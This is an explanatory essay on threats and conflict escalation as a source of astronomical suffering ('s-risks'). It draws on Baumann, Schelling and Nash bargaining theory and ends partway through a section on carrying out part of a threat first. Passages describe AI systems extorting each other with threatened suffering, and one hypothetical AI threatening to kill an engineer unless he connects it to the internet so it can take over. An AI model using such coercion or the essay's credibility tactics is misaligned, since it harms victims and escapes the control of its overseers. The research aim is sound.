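# Threats and conflict escalation as a source of agential s-risks

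## What is an agential s-risk, and what counts as a threat?

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* follows Althaus and Gloor (2016) in defining s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) says the suffering would have to exceed everything that exists now by several orders of magnitude. He therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk, although people killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, by DiGiovanni's figures. Only a civilisation with far more resources than ours could produce that much suffering, for instance one that had settled space or could run very large numbers of digital minds. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer,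 and Baumann calls his own scenarios informed guesses.

Baumann's typology sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An s-risk is incidental when the most efficient way to reach a goal hurts a great many beings as a by-product, and the agent pursuing the goal either does not care or will not accept a less efficient but kinder method. Factory farming works this way on a smaller scale, and a future research programme that simulated sentient creatures in bulk might too. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. An example would be animals living and suffering on many planets as they do in the wild on Earth, though Baumann sees little evidence for this. If humans carried the animals there, he would class the suffering as incidental. An s-risk is agential when an agent causes the suffering deliberately.

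Some people cause suffering because they want others to suffer. A sadist enjoys it, someone who hates a rival religion or ethnic group may want its members to suffer as much as possible, and a believer in retribution thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. But an agent with no interest in suffering itself may also use it to put pressure on somebody else. In Baumann's example, one side in a war threatens to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other side yield. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to found the modern study of threats, wrote that inflicting suffering "gains nothing and saves nothing directly" and can only make people act to avoid it (quoted in Powerbase's *Thomas Schelling*).

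Because harm can be used as leverage, agents that don't value suffering for its own sake can also pose a risk. DiGiovanni considers it unlikely that any given agent would have causing suffering as a goal, but an agent needs only a conflict and an opponent who dreads something to use harm as leverage. The two motives do mix in practice, since long conflicts breed hatred, and a spiteful party may not mind carrying out its threats.

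### The parts of a threat

Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a minimal example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. Alice is the threatener, Bob is the target, and the $1,000 is the demand. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she carries out the threat by pressing the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both keep their $10,000.

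A statement of the form "if you do this, something bad will happen" can be a threat or a warning. Schiller's *Is that a threat?* distinguishes the two by whether the speaker is trying to change the game or only describing it. If Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza, she is threatening him. If Luke gives Biggs the same information, he is warning him, because Luke has no control over whether Wedge throws the punch. The distinction is less clear when speakers describe a decision they themselves made long ago. For example, Schiller found that people disagreed about whether a sign reading "Trespassers will be shot" was a threat or a warning.

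Philosophers usually approach threats through the concept of coercion, and most start from a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his analysis counts a threat as coercion only if the target gives in partly because of it. That condition makes sense for deciding whether to blame someone for what they did at gunpoint. It is less useful for s-risks, because the worst suffering comes when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

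Threats also differ in purpose. A threat meant to stop the target from doing something is deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling coined the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make the target do something. He explained the difference with cars. If I park across your path, I have done my part, and you decide whether to collide. If I am already in your way and you want me to move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash.

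A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, whereas a compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not so much that it can ignore the demand. Both also need a credible assurance about what will happen if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" does not deter someone who expects to be shot anyway. In deterrence, the threatener demonstrates this assurance every day that the target stays put and nobody shoots. In compellence, a party that demands a one-mile retreat has a harder time showing that it will not then demand a second mile.

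Schelling's most important observation for anyone worried about suffering is that a compellent threat can cause a good deal of harm even when it succeeds. A deterrent threat that works hurts no one, but a compellent threat often requires the threatener to begin the punishment and continue until the target acts, since beginning may be the only way to become committed. Schelling added that the threatener must be able to tolerate the action for as long as the pressure takes to work, which makes a blockade a better instrument of compellence than one huge explosion. Suffering is more like the blockade, because someone could inflict it gradually and stop at any moment.

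Deterrence and compellence can overlap. Mueller (2007) prefers to treat them as opposite ends of a continuum, and an order to halt an advance that has already begun falls somewhere in the middle.

### Extortion, retaliation and trade

Whether a threat deters or compels doesn't determine whether it is extortion. A gang that forbids a shopkeeper to call the police is deterring him, but few would call that defensive. To distinguish extortion from trade and retaliation, we need a default outcome, which is what would have happened if nobody had made a threat or an offer. In Baumann's definitions, both parties to a trade change what they do and end up better off than in the default. In extortion, one party threatens to make the other worse off than in the default unless the other hands something over. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but it responds to a harmful or uncooperative act by the other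 party. If Bob got his own button and vowed to press it only if Alice pressed hers, he would be making a retaliatory threat.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives more exact conditions for extortion in *extortion and trade negotiations*. The threatener must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, and the target must find surrender worse than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than both the default and letting the matter drop. Alice and Bob meet these conditions, but so might two firms haggling over a contract, each hinting that it will walk away. Extortion also requires that carrying out the threat leave the target worse off than the default, as Alice's threat would leave Bob. A seller who walks away doesn't meet this condition, because the buyer is no worse off than if they had never met.

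None of this settles who is in the right. Armstrong points out that many of the boycotts of the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on what one takes as the default. Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and tolerate retaliation for practical reasons, since most people would be better off without extortion, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep everyone cooperating. But a justified threat hurts its victims just as much if it is carried out, and Baumann considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion where s-risks are concerned.

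### Which default?

These definitions depend on a default, and people disagree about what it should be. In Baumann's test case, the same law, which punishes bystanders who fail to help in an emergency, can be read as extortion, retaliation or a trade. If the default is what a purely selfish bystander would do, he would walk past, so the state is threatening to make him worse off unless he gives up his time and effort. That is extortion by the definition above. If the default is instead what a decent person would do, walking past is the harmful act and the punishment is retaliation for it. Baumann notes that one could even read the law as a trade, presumably because each citizen accepts a small burden in return for the prospect of rescue.

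He mentions one possible definition of the default, "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". This fails as worded, because Alice is maximising her own utility when she threatens Bob. It has to mean something like what she would have done if she had thought that Bob could not respond to incentives. That version works well enough for the button case, since Alice would then have no reason to spend $500, but the rescue law would still count as extortion.

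Philosophers call this the problem of the baseline. Kiener's *Coercion* briefly defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline to compare against. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ, which correctly makes the owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr later proposed letting preferences decide every case, but then an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be coercing them, since they would prefer free electricity.

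Under Alan Wertheimer's alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the current standard, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, and in particular if it would violate their rights. This is an improvement, but it largely shifts the dispute to what the recipient is owed. The Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* illustrate this with the drowning case. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear whether refusing an easy rescue does. "Pay me and I'll pull you out" is a threat if she has a right to be rescued and an offer if she doesn't.

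A party can also arrange the default in advance. David Zimmerman described an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing, so it looks like an offer, but the islander has no alternative because of the employer. Zimmerman would measure the proposal against what the islander could have had without that interference.

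The two sides in a serious conflict may sincerely believe in different defaults. Armstrong's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Americans thought the default was obviously a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it was just as obvious that countries could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each government could therefore regard its own threats as a response to the other's aggression. This limits any rule like "never give in to extortion, but do punish aggression", because two parties can both follow it and still end up in conflict. As a partial remedy, Armstrong argues that agreeing on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust their expectations once they know what it is.

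### A kidnapping with three parties

In the button example, the target is also the one who gets hurt, but often the person hurt is somebody else. Suppose a gang kidnaps a man and demands a ransom from his family. The gang is the threatener, the family is the target, and the hostage is the victim.

Game theorists describe such a situation with utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a party prefers one outcome to another, given everything it cares about. The numbers here are only illustrative, and comparing them across columns is meaningless.

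| Outcome | Gang | Family | Hostage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping (the default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Family pays, gang frees the hostage | 10 | −10 | −5 |
| Family refuses, gang frees the hostage | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Family refuses, gang kills the hostage | −3 | −50 | −1,000 |

The disagreement point is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Before the kidnapping, the gang and the family had nothing to bargain about, and each would have stayed at 0 without an agreement. If the gang really will kill the hostage when the family refuses, the disagreement point is now −3 for the gang and −50 for the family. Compared with that, the ransom leaves the gang 13 better off and the family 40 better off, which is why Baumann says that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Here, though, the gang created the gains by making failure to agree worse for both sides.

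An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party could do better by changing only its own. This example has at least two. In one, the gang takes a hostage and will kill him unless the family pays, and the family pays. In the other, the family would refuse whatever happened, so the gang takes no hostage. The hostage survives in both. He dies only if something else happens, such as the gang misjudging the family or becoming unable to back down. The paying equilibrium also depends on the family believing the threat, even though killing the hostage would leave the gang 2 worse off than letting him go.

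The hostage has the most to lose but makes no decisions. Changing the number in his column would not change the bargaining, because his suffering affects it only through the family's −50. If the family cared more, the gang could demand more, and if it did not care at all, the gang would have no reason to kidnap him. Once he is taken, though, the family's concern is his only protection. He may well be in the greatest danger when the family cares somewhat, say at −8, and the gang overestimates how much. The gang then kidnaps him and promises to kill him unless it is paid, but the family would rather lose him than pay 10.

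Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a future version of this. An AI system controls important economic resources and has learned what people want from their behaviour. A second AI system tries to extort the first by threatening to do whatever would most effectively violate those preferences, such as killing people. The people are in the hostage's position. Victims on the scale of an s-risk could be even further removed from the negotiation if they were artificial minds that the threatener had created for the purpose and that only the target cared about.

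### Where the idea comes from, and why it involves AI

In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann calls threats one of the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about, and thanks researchers at the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, for making him aware of the issue. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates on s-risks that could arise from AI, while the Center for Reducing Suffering, which publishes Baumann's typology, also studies the ethics behind concern about s-risks. Clifton's (2020) research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, treats threats as part of the wider problem of conflict between powerful AI systems.

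These authors expect AI systems to both make and receive threats. A system that controls money or infrastructure is worth extorting, and a system pursuing its own goals or its owner's may find threats an effective way to achieve them. DiGiovanni argues that such systems could create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wanted it. They would have an incentive to avoid this outcome because it ends up leaving all of them worse off, but human governments have the same incentive to avoid war, and the causes of war between rational governments would also apply to rational machines.

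*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats. Some commitments are believable only if no human can cancel them, which is a reason to hand them over to a machine. Ransomware is a small present-day example because it would work better if victims could be sure of getting their data back after paying.

Baumann lists as an open question what share of the expected harm is due to human threateners and what share to AI ones. Experiments have begun on how the targets of threats can respond. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests ways of making language-model agents that bargain on a person's behalf respond to threats so that the threats are directed away from what the person cares about.

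## Why would anyone threaten an outcome that is extremely bad for the other side?

Suppose Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to do so unless he gives her $1,000. Threatening ten times as much damage as she hopes to gain can make sense because Bob is more likely to yield when he has more to lose, and if he yields, Alice doesn't have to spend the $500.

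### Three ratios

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes the button case with three ratios. The first is what Alice gains if Bob yields divided by what she loses if he refuses and she presses the button, which is $1,000 to $500, or 2. The second is what Bob loses by yielding divided by what he would lose on top of that if she carried out the threat. Yielding costs him $1,000 and being ruined would cost another $9,000, so this ratio is about 0.11. The third is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice if she carries out the threat, which is $10,000 to $500, or 20. Extortion is more attractive when the first and third ratios are high and the second is low.

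If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would fall to 0.2 and she would be risking a lot to gain a little. If she demanded $9,000, the second ratio would rise to 9, and Bob might as well refuse, since yielding would leave him with only $1,000. If she demanded $10, he would probably pay.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. He calls these thresholds heuristics and does not derive them. If Alice always presses the button after a refusal, the first ratio is above 1 exactly when she can break even with a success rate below one half. In this example, she breaks even if Bob yields one time in three. The second ratio is below 1 exactly when the demand is less than half the harm. If both conditions hold, the third does too, because the demand is more than the cost and less than half the harm, so the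 harm must be more than twice the cost. The third ratio is still useful because it doesn't depend on the demand. If it is 2 or lower, no demand can meet the other two conditions.

None of the thresholds is sharp. If Alice expected Bob to yield 80% of the time, she would gain on average from any threat with a first ratio above 0.25.

### How likely does the threat have to seem?

The ratios leave out how likely Bob thinks Alice is to press the button. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a 1959 lecture by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, describes the target as choosing whether to comply or resist without being sure whether the threatener would punish resistance or accept it.

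One of Daniel Ellsberg's examples came from a newspaper. In December 1958, a woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying she would throw a glass of acid in his face unless he filled a bag with banknotes. There was a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge in front of her. The teller handed over $3,420. According to Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, she dropped the bag on the pavement outside and ran away when somebody tried to give it back to her.

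In Casselman's made-up numbers, the teller suffers 0 damage if he refuses and goes unpunished, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he refuses and is punished. His expected damage from refusing is 100 times the probability that she throws the acid, so he should comply if that probability is above one fifth and refuse if it is below. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

Bob can make the same calculation. Paying costs him $1,000, and refusing costs him, on average, $10,000 multiplied by the probability that Alice presses the button. His critical risk is therefore the demand divided by the harm, which is 10%. This assumes that he cares only about his average loss and that paying removes the danger.

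Now suppose that Alice threatens something ten times as bad, such as harm to Bob's family, whose safety he values at $100,000. His critical risk falls to 1%, so he could be 98% sure that she was bluffing and still find it sensible to pay. A very severe threat can therefore work even when the target thinks it is unlikely to be carried out.

But a larger threat helps Alice only if Bob's belief in it falls by less than the harm grows. If he thinks a threat ten times worse is also ten times less likely to be carried out, she gains nothing. How much his belief falls depends largely on why he doubted her. If it was because pressing the button would cost her $500, a button that does ten times the damage for the same $500 is just as believable. If it was because she seemed too decent to ruin him, he will find it even harder to believe that she would hurt his family.

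The calculation takes Bob's belief as given, but in a real crisis each side is trying to work out how determined the other is. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* gives critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a nuclear crisis in which the two sides take turns bargaining with incomplete information. It also reports inconsistencies in earlier analyses, several of which had concluded that the more determined state would prevail.

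### How much can a threat extract?

So far Alice's demand has stayed at $1,000, but she could ask for more. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations involving threats. His model is called bargaining with variable threats because the parties choose what to threaten. It is simplest when the parties can pay each other in money and value every dollar equally. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) works through this case.

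The model has two stages. First, each party declares what it will do if they fail to agree, and these declarations determine the disagreement point. Then the parties choose the joint course of action that gives them the most money in total, and they split their gains over the disagreement point equally.

Alice declares that she will press the button if they fail to agree. Bob has no button, so he can't make a similar threat. Without an agreement, Alice will have $9,500 and Bob will have nothing. If they agree that she won't press it, they will have $20,000 between them, which is $10,500 more. Each gets half of that gain on top of what they would have had without an agreement, so Alice ends with $9,500 + $5,250 = $14,750 and Bob ends with $5,250. This means Bob pays her $4,750, nearly five times what she asked for in the original example.

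Rearranging the sum gives a general rule. Each party receives half of the total, plus or minus half the difference between their payoffs at the disagreement point:

Alice's payoff = ½ × (total) + ½ × (her disagreement payoff − Bob's disagreement payoff)

A threat that would cost Alice x dollars and Bob y dollars if carried out gains her (y − x)/2 dollars, even though she never carries it out. Each extra dollar it would cost Bob gains her 50 cents, and each extra dollar it would cost her loses her 50 cents. She should therefore make the threat more harmful whenever doing so would add more to Bob's cost than to her own.

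Kohlberg and Neyman stress that this method takes account of what a threat costs the party making it. Lloyd Shapley's earlier measure of bargaining power ignores that cost, so it would give Alice $15,000 however much the button cost her. Kohlberg and Neyman also use their method to put a money value on an official's authority to grant building permits, since someone who can obstruct a project can ask to be paid for not doing so.

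Other theorists proposed different rules for dividing the money, but Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, show that the major rules all agree when there are two parties, money is freely transferable and both know all the payoffs. So the other major rules would also give $14,750. The figure still depends on Nash's assumptions, three of which matter a great deal here.

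Nash assumes that threats are binding. If Bob refused and Alice were free to choose again, she would rather keep her $500 than press the button. If Bob knew this, he would pay nothing. Kohlberg and Neyman point out that ordinary equilibrium analysis ignores threats like this because they aren't credible. In that analysis, Alice and Bob both keep their $10,000.

He also assumes full information (each side knows exactly what the other stands to gain and lose) and that the two are certain to reach an agreement. Together these assumptions mean that Alice never has to pay for pressing the button. So in Nash's model, she would still gain $2,500 from having a button that cost $5,000 to press, although Baumann's first ratio would be only 0.5 at that demand. Unlike Nash's formula, Baumann's heuristic allows for the possibility that the threat fails.

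Kalai and Kalai mostly intend the formula for an arbitrator looking for a fair and efficient settlement, rather than as a description of how people behave. They also note that games in which the parties can make binding commitments usually have a great many equilibria. I would therefore read the $14,750 as a measure of the bargaining power the button could give Alice, not as a forecast of what she would get.

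A demand of $4,750 would also require Bob to take the threat much more seriously, because his critical risk would be 47.5% instead of 10%. A threatener who can do more harm can therefore demand more, or keep the same demand and succeed with a target who believes the threat less.

### Why choose suffering?

Alice can have reason to make such a threat even if she doesn't want Bob to suffer. In Nash's formula, y is how bad the threatened outcome is by Bob's own standards, so she will look for the outcome he most wants to prevent, relative to how bad carrying out the threat would be for her.

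Suppose that Bob cares about animals and that Alice has a second button that, for the same $500, would cause great suffering to a thousand animals. Bob considers this as bad as losing $15,000. Alice is indifferent to the animals, but threatening to hurt them gains her ($15,000 − $500)/2 = $7,250, while threatening to destroy Bob's money gains her $4,750. She threatens the animals because that gains her $2,500 more, and she would have threatened to burn paintings if Bob had cared more about those.

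Suffering also lacks some of the natural limits that other harms have. Alice cannot destroy more money than Bob owns, and she can kill him only once. But she could make suffering last longer or inflict it on more victims, and a target who cared about each victim would find each addition worse. Alice cannot demand more than Bob has, but even when she demands all of it, a worse threat would lower his critical risk further, so she could still have a reason to make one.

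This implies that agents who care a great deal about suffering are especially exposed to threats of it. In *Heuristics*, Baumann suggests that a target could hide or misrepresent its values so that a threatener cannot find the most effective threat. (He says this would lower the second ratio, but by his formula it would raise it, which is what the target wants.) But concealment can backfire. In the kidnapping example, the hostage was in the most danger when the gang overestimated how much his family would pay.

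Another way to become a less attractive target is to own things that nobody else can use. If Bob had a PhD instead of $10,000, and Alice had a button that would annul it and erase everything he had learned, she could hurt him badly but he would have nothing to give her. Baumann admits this may not be very practical.

### What keeps threats small?

If a threat were certain to succeed, the threatener would never have to carry it out and would lose nothing by making it too large. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, contrasts this with a promise. Someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess when the promise works. So the main reason to keep a threat small is that it might fail and have to be carried out.

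The table shows what happens if Alice changes the size of her threat and its cost changes in proportion. She always demands $1,000 and always carries out the threat if Bob refuses.

| Size of threat | Cost to Alice | Harm to Bob | Bob's critical risk | How often Bob must yield for Alice to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | $100 | $2,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Original | $500 | $10,000 | 10% | 33% |
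| Ten times | $5,000 | $100,000 | 1% | 83% |

The largest threat can work even if Bob barely believes it, but Alice loses money on it unless he yields about five times in six. Baumann therefore doubts that threateners would always choose the largest threat, though he says the question needs a better formal account. This reason for choosing a smaller threat disappears if Alice can increase the harm without increasing her own cost, for example with a technology that makes suffering cheap to produce.

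Schelling analyses a threat that might fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the target never receiving the message or having already committed itself so that it cannot comply. In this model, the best threat is the smallest one that still persuades the target. Suppose there is a three in four chance that Alice's threat fails for such a reason. If she commits herself to pressing the button after any refusal, she gains $1,000 a quarter of the time and loses $500 otherwise, for an average loss of $125. If she instead commits herself to an 11% chance of pressing it, the risk is still above Bob's critical risk, so he pays whenever he can, and she gains about $209 on average. She could get the same average result by threatening, with certainty, to destroy 11% of his money for 11% of the cost.

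The conclusion changes if targets differ in how much they fear the threat. Schelling compares two populations of burglars. If some steal for money and the rest steal for fun, raising the penalty beyond what deters the first group has no further effect, because no available penalty will deter the second. If burglars instead vary smoothly in how much they fear the penalty, each increase deters a few more. A threatener who doesn't know how much its target cares is in the second situation, so it has a reason to threaten more than it thinks is needed.

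The risk of accidents is another reason to make moderate threats. A watchdog fierce enough to deter every trespasser may also bite the postman. Schelling shows that if the risk of accidentally carrying out a threat grows with its size, the threatener should again choose the smallest threat that works. Equipment costs can favor either smaller or larger threats. For example, a threatener who needs only tear gas may bring a grenade because grenades are cheaper.

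Credibility can be a problem even when the payoffs favour the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes a scenario in which an AI system wants an engineer to connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world. It threatens that if he refuses, it will kill him after it has taken over. The AI has a lot to gain and little to lose, but once it had taken over, it would have no reason to carry out the threat. If the engineer can switch it off first, the threat doesn't work.

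### Other people's reactions

The example has so far involved only Alice and Bob, but in reality other people would be watching, which could change the stakes for both of them. If Bob pays, he may attract more threats. Suppose he expects two further demands of $1,000 if he gives in and none if he refuses. Giving in would then cost him $3,000 in total, and his critical risk would rise from 10% to 30%.

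Carrying out the threat would also affect Alice's reputation. It would show that she was ruthless, which could make her next threat more believable. A mafia member or school bully might gain authority or status this way. But other people may stop trading with her or punish her. Baumann expects the reputational effects to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he is far from sure.

In Nash's model, a fine for making a threat deters Alice more than an equal fine for carrying it out. A fine that she pays only if she presses the button adds to her cost of carrying out the threat, and each dollar of it reduces her gain by 50 cents, so it would have to reach $9,500 to remove her $4,750 profit. A fine for making the threat at all would only have to be $4,750, because she would pay all of it whether or not Bob gives in. Laws against extortion generally punish the threat itself. Baumann thinks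 they work reasonably well for ordinary people, who are afraid of being punished, but a threatener that no court could reach would not have that fear.

Most agents have an interest in making extortion harder, because extortion leaves people worse off overall and few can be confident that they will always be the ones making the threats. But each would prefer that the others make the sacrifices this requires. According to Baumann, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain kept it.

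Shared values can restrain a threatener without any punishment. Suppose Alice also dislikes animal suffering, and pressing the second button would bother her as much as losing $5,000. With the $500 it costs to press, her total cost is $5,500, so she now gains ($15,000 − $5,500)/2 = $4,750 from the threat, the same as she would gain by threatening Bob's money. If she cared any more about the animals, she would threaten the money instead, so Bob would still face extortion but the animals would be safe.

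This gives people who worry about suffering some reason to persuade others, especially powerful people, to care about it. Baumann regards the argument as weak, because spreading a value also gives extortionists more people to threaten through it. In the example, Alice's concern for the animals protects them. Persuading a bystander who has money but no way to retaliate would only give her another target.

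### Counterthreats

Bob could also get a button. In Baumann's version, it destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and he is certain to press it if Alice presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000, if we allow him to go into debt. Baumann's first ratio falls from 2 to 0.4, and his third from 20 to 4.4.

By Baumann's heuristics, this makes the threat much less attractive, but it helps Bob less in Nash's model. Alice's gain is now ($11,000 − $2,500)/2 = $4,250, so she ends with $14,250 instead of $14,750. Bob's button saves him only $500 because its effect depends on how much more it hurts her than him. It also weakens his position slightly in one respect. His critical risk for the original demand falls from 10% to about 9%, because he has bound himself to lose another $1,000 if she carries out her threat.

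Bob would need an equally powerful button to cancel Alice's advantage, one that destroyed $10,000 of her money at a cost of $500 to him. Neither could then extract anything from the other, and each would keep $10,000. Baumann says it would likewise have made little sense for either side in the Cold War to demand money under threat of a nuclear attack. But if both buttons were pressed, Alice and Bob would each end up $500 in debt. Their combined loss would be $21,000, twice as much as from Alice's button alone. Counterthreats can make it less likely that anyone carries out a threat while making the result worse if someone does.

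A button acquired for defense can also look like preparation for extortion. Even if Alice had no button, Bob's weaker button would gain him ($2,000 − $1,000)/2 = $500 in Nash's model if he used it for extortion. Alice cannot tell from the button alone whether he intends only to defend himself, and she may respond by getting a stronger one.

### Several targets and several threateners

A threat against many people who share the same concerns works differently from a threat against one. Suppose Alice could take $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. If the ten don't cooperate, she can threaten them one at a time, as Baumann suggests may happen with ransomware. If they all retaliate when she threatens any of them, each threat could gain her only a tenth of what she could get from Bob, while exposing her to just as much retaliation. Threatening all ten at once is also difficult,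 since each may refuse to pay, hoping the others will. Baumann wonders whether a group of agents, or an advanced AI system, could protect itself by splitting up in this way, but he isn't confident that it would work.

Several parties may also threaten the same target. Suppose Carol, who also has $10,000, acquires a button just like Alice's. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's approach to any number of parties by considering every group a party could join and how large a lead that group could secure over everyone else. Under their formula, Alice and Carol would each gain about $3,170, leaving Bob with about $3,670. With ten such threateners, each would gain only about $860, and Bob would keep about $1,360. Additional threateners therefore leave Bob worse off and reduce one another's gains.

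That calculation still assumes that everybody reaches an agreement. Baumann considers a worse possibility, which he calls a threat auction, in which threateners compete by making ever larger threats. If Bob can satisfy only one of them, he has most reason to give in to whoever threatens the worst outcome. Some of the others may then carry out their threats.

Baumann tentatively thinks that such auctions would not work very well. If ten people each demand $1,000 from Bob, and paying them all would take everything he has, paying is no better for him than being ruined. The more people threaten Bob, the more reason he has to adopt a policy of refusing them all, and threateners who foresee this have less reason to start. I find this persuasive if threateners can still change their minds, but much less reassuring if they have already bound themselves to carry out their threats before discovering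 how many others have done the same.

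## How can a threat be made credible when carrying it out is costly?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that Alice will press the button if Bob refuses. But she has to give him a reason to believe it.

### Working backwards

The button case has three moves. Alice decides whether to make the threat. If she does, Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button. Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, which means starting from the last move and working backward. At the last move, Alice would rather keep her $500 than press the button. Bob foresees this, so he refuses to pay. Alice foresees his refusal, so she expects to gain nothing from the threat.

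An ordinary equilibrium doesn't have to pass this test. Suppose Alice plans to press after any refusal and Bob plans to pay. Neither would gain by changing only their own plan, because Bob would be ruined if he refused, and Alice doesn't have to press if he pays. But Bob pays only because he expects Alice to do something she wouldn't want to do if he refused. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection to exclude such cases. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies would still form an equilibrium starting from any point in the game, including points the players don't expect to reach. Alice's plan fails this requirement at the point just after Bob refuses.

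Philosophers disagree about whether a rational Alice would carry out her threat. If she wouldn't, she can make it work only by changing what she will do, or what Bob believes she will do, before he chooses.

### Giving up the choice

Schelling's classic example of making a threat credible is an army that burns the bridge behind it. While the bridge stands, the enemy may keep advancing because it expects the army to retreat. Burning the bridge makes fighting the army's best remaining option.

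Cutting off your own retreat works well for defence, because soldiers who can't retreat have a reason to fight. Alice has no such reason to press the button, so she would need something like a timer that presses it at noon unless Bob has paid. She must be unable to stop the timer, and it must reliably stop if he pays. Bob also has to find out about it while he can still pay. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gains nothing if the other driver doesn't see it.

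Alice could also hand the decision to someone else. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) credit Schelling with the idea that a player can commit by giving an agent an irreversible instruction. The instruction must be irreversible because Alice would otherwise cancel it as soon as Bob refused. Economists have disagreed about whether the other side must be able to see the arrangement. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that hidden delegation could not really change the outcome, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change the outcome drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

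A third method leaves Alice free to back down but makes it expensive. Schelling imagined a house buyer who bets a third party a large sum that he won't pay more than a certain price. Alice could likewise deposit $600 with Carol, who keeps it if Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press. Backing down would then cost Alice $600 and pressing only $500, so she would press. But Carol gets nothing if Alice presses, so when Alice is about to press, Carol would gladly accept $100 to release her from the bet. If Bob expects this deal, he can ignore the threat, so Alice needs a third party who won't renegotiate.

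A public declaration can work the same way, with reputation as the deposit. A large audience can't easily meet to release a government from its word, although it may forget or not care. Targets can make such declarations too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of the United States' public policy of never giving in to terrorists' ransom demands. If Bob had staked $4,000 worth of reputation on never paying, yielding would cost him $5,000 in total, and his critical risk would rise from 10% to 50%. But if Alice's timer were already running, he would still do better to pay, and his declaration would only have made paying more expensive.

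### Automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence poses the same problem on a much larger scale, since a country that has already been destroyed gains nothing by destroying its attacker. In 1960 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer connected to a device that could destroy all human life. The computer would set off the device if it detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Nobody could doubt that the machine would retaliate, but Kahn thought it unacceptable because nobody could control it if deterrence failed.

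The Soviet Union built a more limited system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command had failed, Perimeter could launch rockets to broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. By most accounts, the system worked only if the leadership had activated it in a crisis, and a small crew in a bunker made the final decision to launch.

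The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to make the threat of retaliation more believable to the Americans. It may have been more useful for reassuring Soviet leaders. If they received an ambiguous warning of an attack, they could wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

An automatic system takes away the threatener's chance to back down, which also makes mistakes harder to correct. If such a system inflicted suffering over a long period, it could continue after the threatener was dead and the threat was no longer useful to anyone.

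### Carrying out part of the threat first

Baumann mentions carrying out part of a threat as a way to show commitment. Suppose Alice can press the button ten times, and each press costs her $50 and destroys $1,000 of Bob's money. If Bob refuses her demand, she could press once and ask again.

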